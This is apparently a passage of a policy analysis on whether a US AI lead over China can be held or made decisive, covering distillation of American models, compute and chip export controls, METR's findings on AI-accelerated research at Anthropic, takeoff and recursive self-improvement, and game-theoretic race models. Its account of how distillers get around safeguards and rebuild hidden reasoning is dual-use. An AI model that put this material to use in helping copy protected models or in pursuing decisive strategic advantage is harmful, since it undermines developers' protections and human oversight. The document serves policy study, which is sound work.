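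Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to prevent. Distillers can also rebuild hidden reasoning. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when researchers trained them on the reconstructions.

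Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a customer uses Claude to write software, most of the editing and testing happens on the customer's machine, where the customer can see every action. A Chinese developer can record those actions, run the code to see whether it works, and train on the successful examples without seeing the model's reasoning. Coding is also the skill that would do most to speed up the leader's research, since AI research is mostly software work.

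These defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. The company would bear that cost alone, but every American developer benefits if the national lead grows, so each has a reason to leave such defences to the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Its author objects that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. Many developers do use it legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models.

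### Compute, revenue and research speed

A lead in compute lasts longer than a lead in methods because rivals can learn methods by querying a model or hiring the person who designed its training run, but they can't get chips that way. Compute can also pay for itself, since a company with a better model earns more from customers and can buy more chips to train the next one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' count, and most give away their best models. A leader that moves too many chips from serving customers to research can weaken this cycle by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips.

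Income from other businesses can protect a company that falls behind in AI. ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models while it becomes more self-sufficient. Among American developers, Google can likewise use its large existing business to finance a recovery after a bad year.

Followers can partly replace chips with better software, but it's unclear how far. Relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Most of the progress may come from better data, in which case distillation and second-hand datasets would pass much of it on to followers. Some may also come from methods that work better with more compute, which would favour the leader even after everyone knew about them.

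Talent has a similar limit, according to the AI Futures Project. In its model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, each as good as the best humans today, speeds up progress only 25 times, because they have to share the same computers for their experiments. The group concludes that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much talent. That may go too far, because if returns diminished evenly throughout the range, four times the researchers would mean nearly twice the speed. The true effect is probably smaller, since the researchers in the model are also much better than average, but it may not be negligible.

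Parrack makes the corresponding estimate for compute. One leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks may amount to about 1.9 times the research speed if both have equally capable AI. More compute lets a developer run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack's two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute:

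research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio)

A developer that wants to double its speed therefore needs about four times the compute. Diminishing returns also mean that a developer that gives up some compute loses a smaller share of its speed. If the American developer moved half its chips to safety work, it would lose about 30 percent of its research speed and would still be about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart.

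In IFP's calculation, a constant compute ratio gives a constant lead, but in Parrack's it gives a constant difference in speed, so the lead keeps growing. If an American developer did research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese developer would make a little over six months of progress for every 12 the American developer made, and the gap would widen by nearly six months a year. Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 show no such growth. Drafting may have let Chinese developers make up the difference each year, or the speed advantage may have been smaller until AI systems began to do a substantial share of the research.

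If the second explanation is right, the compute advantage will matter more in future than it has so far. Anthropic expects this because more compute helps a company discover better methods, and AI systems will do more and more of that work. Chinese researchers have also suggested that AI models able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will lack. But Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models in their own research, so they share some of the gain while they have access.

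### The case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. They would have to stop Chinese companies from obtaining American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and from distilling American models. Anthropic also wanted Washington to keep promoting exports of American AI. If this succeeded, China would not have the equivalent of America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Otherwise, Chinese models would stay only a few months behind, and Beijing could win customers around the world with cheap systems that were good enough.

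The paper gives no calculation for the range, but it can be checked against IFP's relation. Without distillation, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a lead of 13 months. If Chinese companies also lost the two-thirds of their compute that comes from American chips, the ratio would triple to 48 and the lead would grow to about 18 months. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of almost 170. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the whole United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, which would give a lead of only just over 11 months.

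The lower half of Anthropic's range therefore looks possible if both routes close almost completely, which would take time because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already own. The upper half would require a much larger compute gap than anyone cited here expects by 2028, or a leader whose AI systems speed up its research enough to pull away. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, was more cautious in March 2025. It called it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, which is about the lead Anthropic sets as a goal (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*).

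Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Chinese models compete with Claude, often at lower prices, so restrictions on their developers would help Anthropic keep customers, and American export promotion could bring it new ones. But it has also given up revenue to stop distillation, which suggests that it believes its argument, though this isn't evidence for the 24-month figure.

Export controls have worked where governments enforced them. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has delayed releases because it has less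 access to advanced chips. One would expect such a delay if rented chips mattered, though the company has not necessarily fallen behind for good.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that it is harder for chip controls to affect individual training runs than an entire ecosystem. A Chinese company may still get enough chips to train one strong model, even if the country has too few to run it for everyone who wants it. A strong Chinese release is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed.

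China could also narrow the lead by concentrating its chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. In its scenario, Beijing puts two-thirds of China's share into one national project, which gives that project 10 percent of the world total. The leading American company has only 15 to 20 percent, because several companies divide the American total. The United States has five times as many chips as China, but its leading company has only 1.5 to two times as many as the Chinese project. By IFP's relation, that is a lead of two or three months. The AI Futures Project itself forecasts three to six months.

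### Can China make its own chips?

Most available evidence suggests that China can't make enough chips to close the gap in the next few years. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it isn't allowed to sell to China. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That percentage can halve even if Huawei's output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows much faster.

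Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need a very fast type of memory that China can't yet make in large quantities, and 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Even with Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory, Huawei needed about twice as much of both to match Nvidia's top server, according to the AI Futures Project.

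Some evidence suggests that China could narrow the lead. Huawei can already design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, an older but still capable model. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which would make it less dependent on Nvidia even if those chips are slower. China also has abundant cheap energy, so it can tolerate inefficient hardware better than most countries. When the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry. China turned down better chips during a shortage, so it presumably expects its own manufacturers to improve.

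Some critics believe export controls speed up this improvement by giving Chinese manufacturers a captive market. Anthropic says there is little evidence that Chinese production will challenge American leadership, and notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began. Beijing's response to the H200 offer partly supports the critics, since Beijing apparently feared that American chips would take sales from Chinese ones. But a captive market doesn't give Chinese manufacturers the machines they lack. Most of these production estimates come from American organisations that favour strict controls, so they may understate what China can produce.

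The AI Futures Project expects China to make its own chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States and its allies also cut off key equipment and components. With weak enforcement, it thinks a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it thinks the United States could keep a large lead until 2035 or later. The group's confidence in America depends on its forecast that AI will begin to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028. If that doesn't happen until the 2030s, it agrees that China will be in a strong position.

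## When could a temporary lead become decisive?

The case for pressing a lead rests largely on an argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that whether a lead becomes decisive depends on the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, the first developer to enter it will probably finish before a rival a few months behind has begun. If it lasts decades, many developers will go through it at the same time and none will get far ahead. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

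Bostrom described the speed of improvement as a ratio:

speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Once AI does much of that work, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Takeoff speeds up as long as effort grows faster than difficulty.

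In a 2019 post titled "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, argued that a slower takeoff could be just as dangerous. In the past, a country needed to be decades ahead in technology to overpower its rivals. If AI produces decades of technical progress in a few years, a much shorter lead could give the same technological advantage. The leader could then win even if its rivals were well into their own takeoffs.

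### How a seven-month lead could triple

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of a rival that works at the same pace, and then reaches a point where its AI triples the speed of its research. By the time the rival reaches that point seven months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old pace. Its lead in capability has tripled, even though the rival is still seven months behind.

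capability gap = calendar lead × (leader's new speed ÷ rival's old speed)

At the usual 14 points a year, 21 months of progress is about 24 points on Epoch AI's index. For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

This result assumes that the rival does not speed up before it reaches the same point. That may be wrong, because Chinese companies already use American models in their research. If those models made the rival one and a half times as fast, it would reach that point after four and two-thirds months. The leader would have made 14 months of progress by then, and the gap would have doubled instead of tripled. The gap would be smaller still if the rival also copied the leader's methods.

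The speed-up must also apply to research as a whole. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, tripling coding speed makes the project only one and a half times as fast. The seven-month lead would then grow to ten and a half months of capability. The example also assumes that new improvements don't become harder to find.

Even if all this holds, a single tripling of research speed widens the gap only until the rival speeds up too. The gap then stays at 21 months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in seven. For the lead to become decisive, the leader would have to use its better systems in those seven months to do something the rival couldn't later undo, or its research would have to keep accelerating.

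By the same arithmetic, a leader that wanted to use its lead to pause could stop for four and two-thirds of the seven months and still make seven months of progress in the rest. When the rival reached the same point, the capability gap would be as large as before, but the rival would now need only two and a third months to close it.

The argument is weaker between American companies. A two-month lead that tripled would still be only six months, and a company would have to prevail over its own government as well as its competitors. A country, or a company backed by one, could more plausibly gain a decisive advantage.

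### RAND's model of economic dominance

A country might also turn a temporary lead into a permanent one through its economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) applies Bostrom's idea to competition over artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap that keeps widening while the follower becomes less and less able to challenge the leader. Earlier technological leads eroded. The author's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the examples of Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors.

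The model has one leader and one follower, and it tracks their AI capabilities, how widely they use AI, and their computing infrastructure. A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In a development flywheel, widespread use generates data that improves the AI models, which leads to more use. In a hardware moat, the leader invests its income from AI in more computing power, which brings better AI models and more income. The hardware moat can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because a follower that has copied an AI model still needs the data centres.

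The author ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A run counted as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent of runs met this test, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. The median time was about ten years for runs with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years for runs without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

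A hundredfold gap is extreme. If both sides started with equal incomes, the ratio between them would have to rise by 58 percent every year to reach 100 in a decade, or more than quadruple every year to reach it in three years.

Self-reinforcing AI research played a part in 96 percent of the decisive runs. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs became decisive without it, nearly all of them through the hardware moat; the flywheel alone was almost never enough. The author suggests that a leader may not need to win the race at the frontier if it wins on deployment and infrastructure, but this happened in only about 2 percent of the model's runs.

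The "40 to 60 percent" figure depends on which assumptions the author chose to test, so it is not the chance that a lead in AI will become decisive. Suppose, for example, that dominance requires a feedback strength above 1. If a researcher tests values spread evenly from 0 to 2, half the runs end in dominance. If the researcher tests values from 0 to 4, three-quarters do, even though the evidence about AI has not changed.

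A simulation like this can show which assumptions are enough to produce dominance, how much each one matters, and how policies compare within the model. Measures that slowed the leader's research and restricted its expansion prevented dominance in more than 90 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, even when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. They prevented it in only 12 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion. In both cases, weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late.

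The model can't show how strong the feedback is in reality. It also leaves out allies, other countries and military power, so a country could reach the hundredfold threshold and still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. The author presents the results as a description of how such competition works, not as a forecast. The results offer little guidance to a leader deciding whether to give up six weeks. A longer initial advantage can matter, but in the typical run where a lead becomes decisive, that takes a decade.

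### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Both the seven-month example and RAND's results depend mostly on whether AI can keep accelerating AI research. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors call this self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. Whether this happens depends on three quantities:

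return to research × research gain per point × points per gain in efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth in research effort. Efficiency rises when a model of a given capability takes less compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. They set the last term at 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

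Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain has been about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Engineers at Anthropic reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when the company's best model scored 16 points lower, AI tools had no clear benefit. To pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out passing the threshold in the near future.

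Acceleration can also begin and then stall, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Shortages of data, of compute for experiments or of human judgement could end a growth spurt in the same way.

The gains could also be narrow. AI may become much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at diplomacy or running a factory. A country with this kind of lead might excel at mathematics and hacking without being superior overall. Still, Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power.

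*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the self-improvement loop with three quantities: how much an improvement helps later research, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to speed up research. If that delay were four months, for example, a leader seven months ahead would complete only one full round before its rival reached the same starting point. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one, which would lengthen this delay.

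#### METR's findings at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a loop comes from Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, covers the main findings at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

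METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the main advances by itself. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

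Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, part of Anthropic's lead is knowing how to use AI in research.

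METR's result is compatible with the 9 percent estimate, because a company can use AI to double its pace once and then stay at that pace. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the faster progress would have to produce further speed-ups without more outside inputs. METR also had newer data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

The true speed-up may be smaller than twofold. METR noted that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of the change may also have come from a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but linked it to reasoning models. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports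 that METR thinks a breakthrough or a wave of hiring may have started the acceleration, but that neither can explain why it has lasted.

Evidence about individual researchers is even harder to interpret. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was no worse or wordier, he calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree.

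Public scores don't yet show the national lead widening as in the seven-month example. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead is about eight points, and at twice that pace it would be about 16. But Kimi K3 was only about five points behind the best released American models in July 2026. Chinese developers may have sped up too, or the lead may have widened only when counting models that American companies haven't released. METR's estimate relied partly on three such models, and thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

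#### What happens if the acceleration compounds?

Anthropic has set a threshold for itself at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August the company said it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the review.

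Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a simplified calculation, a year's worth of progress takes six months at twice the old pace. If the pace doubles again after each such step, the next steps take three months, six weeks and three weeks, and the total never exceeds 12 months however many steps follow. A lead of a few months could then be decisive. But the calculation assumes that the pace doubles every time and that no resource runs short, and one doubling is poor evidence that the doublings would continue indefinitely.

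METR's report nevertheless alarmed many people who were already worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027 after all. It also reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, and that one sceptic thought METR's report was "missing too much" to settle the matter. The evidence makes continued acceleration a serious possibility, but it does not show that a lead of a few months is already enough to become decisive.

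### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the contest between great powers depends on how well they spread new technologies through their economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions did this most effectively, though they had not necessarily invented the technologies. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Curtis (2026) summarises the evidence that Britain's advantage in the first industrial revolution, America's rise past Britain and Germany in the second, and America's lead in the information age all depended less on invention than on adoption.

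The largest gains come late because adoption takes work. Firms have to reorganise, workers need new skills, and somebody has to build the infrastructure, which for AI includes data centres, power stations and transmission lines. A country that invents a technology gets an early burst of growth, but a rival that adopts it more widely can overtake the inventor over the following decades.

If Ding is right, a leading country should worry less about a few months at the frontier and more about supplying electricity, training workers and helping ordinary firms use AI. Postponing a training run would do little harm while businesses were still learning to use existing models, but holding back a finished model could do more, because it would delay adoption. A leader hoping for an intelligence explosion would instead start the next training run as soon as possible and might keep its best model for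 its own researchers.

Wider adoption also carries a risk for the leader, since rivals could distil its models through any customer abroad. Curtis partly accepts this, arguing that America should spread its technology mainly with allies, through shared infrastructure and standards. He believes China is ahead in building the infrastructure for diffusion, and cites its state-led industrial policy and the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways, power and digital networks across much of the world. But he admits the programme's record is mixed. New ports and railways are also at best indirect evidence that Chinese firms will use AI more productively.

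Ding's historical cases are also limited because steam engines and electric motors did not design their own successors, so an inventor's lead could not compound in the way that Bostrom and Kokotajlo feared. If AI research becomes self-sustaining, the leader might gain an overwhelming advantage before the slower benefits of adoption can affect the outcome. Otherwise, the decades that adoption takes will matter far more than a seven-month lead.

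For a company, the closest equivalent to diffusion is the cycle in which customers bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips let the company serve more customers. This cycle is a good reason to consolidate a lead, even if it never produces a decisive advantage.

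## What do models of races say a leader should do?

A leader's rivals react to what it does, even if its lead will never become decisive. Researchers usually study these reactions with game theory. They specify the players, the options each player has and how much each player values each outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

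Race models mostly imply that a leader should use its lead to work on safety when the risk of disaster is high, and press the lead when the risk is low. They differ on how high the risk must be before safety comes first, and on whether a wider lead makes a race safer. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, such as the chance of disaster or how much a rival minds losing. The numbers below therefore illustrate the arguments and are not forecasts.

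### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

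A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the leader's advantage in capability. Its payoff would then be about the leader's safety minus the lead. If it stays behind, its payoff is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. These are equal when

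leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

The leader chooses this level because it is the safest at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.4 raises its safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent. If a setback to the runner-up widens the lead from 0.1 to 0.2, the leader can double its safety to 0.4 and still win. Halving enmity would have the same effect, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

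A leader in this model should therefore spend its whole lead on safety. The teams cannot change their capabilities, so the model doesn't directly cover whether to develop faster first. If they could change them, a leader would have reason to widen its lead until it equalled the enmity, but no further, because at that point it would already be certain to win with complete safety.

The formula also shows why a longer lead between countries may not leave more room for safety than a shorter one between companies. If Washington's lead over Beijing is three times as long as one American company's lead over another, but Washington cares three times as much about losing as the leading company does, both leaders can maintain the same level of safety. Having more competitors also shrinks the lead. In the model, the average gap between the top two teams is half as large with five teams as with two.

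### Why knowing rivals' positions can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

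A team that knows nothing has little to gain from a small cut in safety. Cutting safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points, but it also adds a ten percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. A runner-up that knows it is 0.2 behind knows how large a cut it needs to win. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.2, which makes disaster 80 percent likely. Wide leads don't fully make up for narrow ones, because safety can't rise above 1.

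More openness can still help if the teams already know their own capabilities. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability, 67 percent when all capabilities are public, and 50 percent when no team knows any capability, including its own.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers have since learned from benchmarks roughly where they stand, although they are still uncertain how far they are from much more powerful systems. A leader today can hide some of its progress, but it can't return the industry to complete ignorance, which is the safest case in the model.

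The model probably overstates the danger of a close race, because in it even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance has a large effect on who wins. If a company can finish a few weeks behind and still keep most of its customers, it has less reason to take risks to come first.

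### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a wider lead always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, reaches a different result because in its model either side can deploy a dangerous technology before understanding it.

Two states compete for a strategic advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level at the end of each period. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster, and between −1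 and 0 for losing. The size of the loss again represents enmity.

The laggard's reasoning is easiest to see in a simplified version in which it has one attempt and will certainly lose if it waits. It should gamble if

enmity × chance that the attempt ends the race > chance of disaster

An attempt ends the race if it brings either victory or disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is 11 percent. If an attempt has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, the laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.22. If the laggard has such weak technology that an attempt has only a 15 percent chance of ending the race, the laggard gambles only when enmity is above about 0.73.

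In the full model, a hostile and fairly capable laggard can make an unequal race more dangerous than a tie. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy technology that is just as powerful as before but that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, catching up reduces the risk of disaster from 11 percent to 1 percent per attempt. A gap can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

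If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits and a gap is safer than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that even a reckless attempt would be unlikely to succeed. The risk can then rise as the laggard starts to catch up and fall again once the laggard draws level.

A leader facing a hostile rival should therefore be wary of pressing for a slightly wider lead. The wider gap may make the rival desperate enough to gamble while still leaving the gamble some chance of success. China may be such a rival, since it is only months behind the United States and the two governments distrust each other. An American company that falls behind another is less likely to be desperate, because it can specialise, merge or keep selling older models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory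 study, also found that participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development.

Making a technology safer can also make a disaster more likely in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions if deploying one carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy them at every stage. Reducing the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent can therefore increase the total risk. A leader that shares its safety methods with a rival can be confident of reducing the total risk only if the methods improve safety enough to outweigh any resulting increase in deployment.

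These results are a best case in one respect, because Stafford and colleagues always take the lowest-risk equilibrium when their model has several. They also keep the speed of research fixed, so they compare leads of different sizes but don't model the decision to widen one. They advise against concluding in general that outsiders should adjust the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. A laggard in their model can only deploy early, whereas in models of preventive war it can also attack.

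### When unsafe play spreads

Developers may also copy whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation.

Pairs of players race through a fixed number of development rounds. A safe player gives up some payoff in each round and advances at a speed of 1. An unsafe player gives up nothing and advances faster, for example at 1.5, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains. The players divide a small payoff in each round, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize, which they share if they tie. Some players are conditionally safe: they start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

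In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the payoffs along the way. If everyone plays unsafely, they all finish 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. Universal safe play therefore gives a higher average payoff if

risk of a setback > 1 − 1 ÷ speed of unsafe play

At a speed of 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent. But safe play spreads only at a much higher risk. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, so before setbacks it collects three times as much in total, and sooner. Safe play therefore spreads only if

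risk of a setback > 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × speed of unsafe play)

At the same speed, this threshold is 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads even though the players would do better on average if everyone played safely.

In a very long race, the final prize is so distant that the payoff in each round matters more. The table uses an example from Han and colleagues in which players share a payoff of 4 in every round and playing safe lowers a player's payoff by 1. It assumes nobody detects unsafe players in the long race.

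| Race | Risk of a setback | Play that spreads | Play with the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Short | 33–78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Short | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |
| Very long | Below 25% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Very long | 25–50% | Conditionally safe | Unsafe |
| Very long | Above 50% | Conditionally safe | Safe |

The long race has the opposite problem, because at moderate risk players are more cautious than would be best for them on average. Detection also matters more there. An unsafe player that is caught loses its payoff for the round, which in a short race is tiny compared with the final prize.

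In the short race, safe play is less likely to spread when there are more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player who wins the prize. With five teams and a speed of 1.5, safe play spreads only if the risk of a setback exceeds 94 percent.

These averages count only the players' payoffs, so they do not imply that society should accept a 33 percent risk in a short race. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which one player's disaster harms its opponent. The thresholds for the short race stayed the same, but this version still left out harm to the public. If a failed AI system could harm people outside the industry, unsafe play would be socially harmful at a much lower risk.

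All players start level in this model, so it doesn't directly address what a leader should do, but a head start can be added. A safe leader then beats an unsafe rival that moves 1.5 times as fast if its lead is more than a third of the distance the rival still has to cover. Measured in months of work at the safe pace, a seven-month lead is enough only if the rival has less than 21 months left, and a two-month lead only if it has less than six. A leader can therefore develop safely with less risk of losing near the end of a race than near the beginning, provided it knows where the end is.

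Who competes with whom can also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places players in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. When all players had the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few players had many more connections than others, unsafe play became much less common. This offers some support for Amodei's view that a leading company can influence safety practice across the industry. But the influential players in the model are those with many connections, and they need not be ahead.

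### Patent races and leapfrogging

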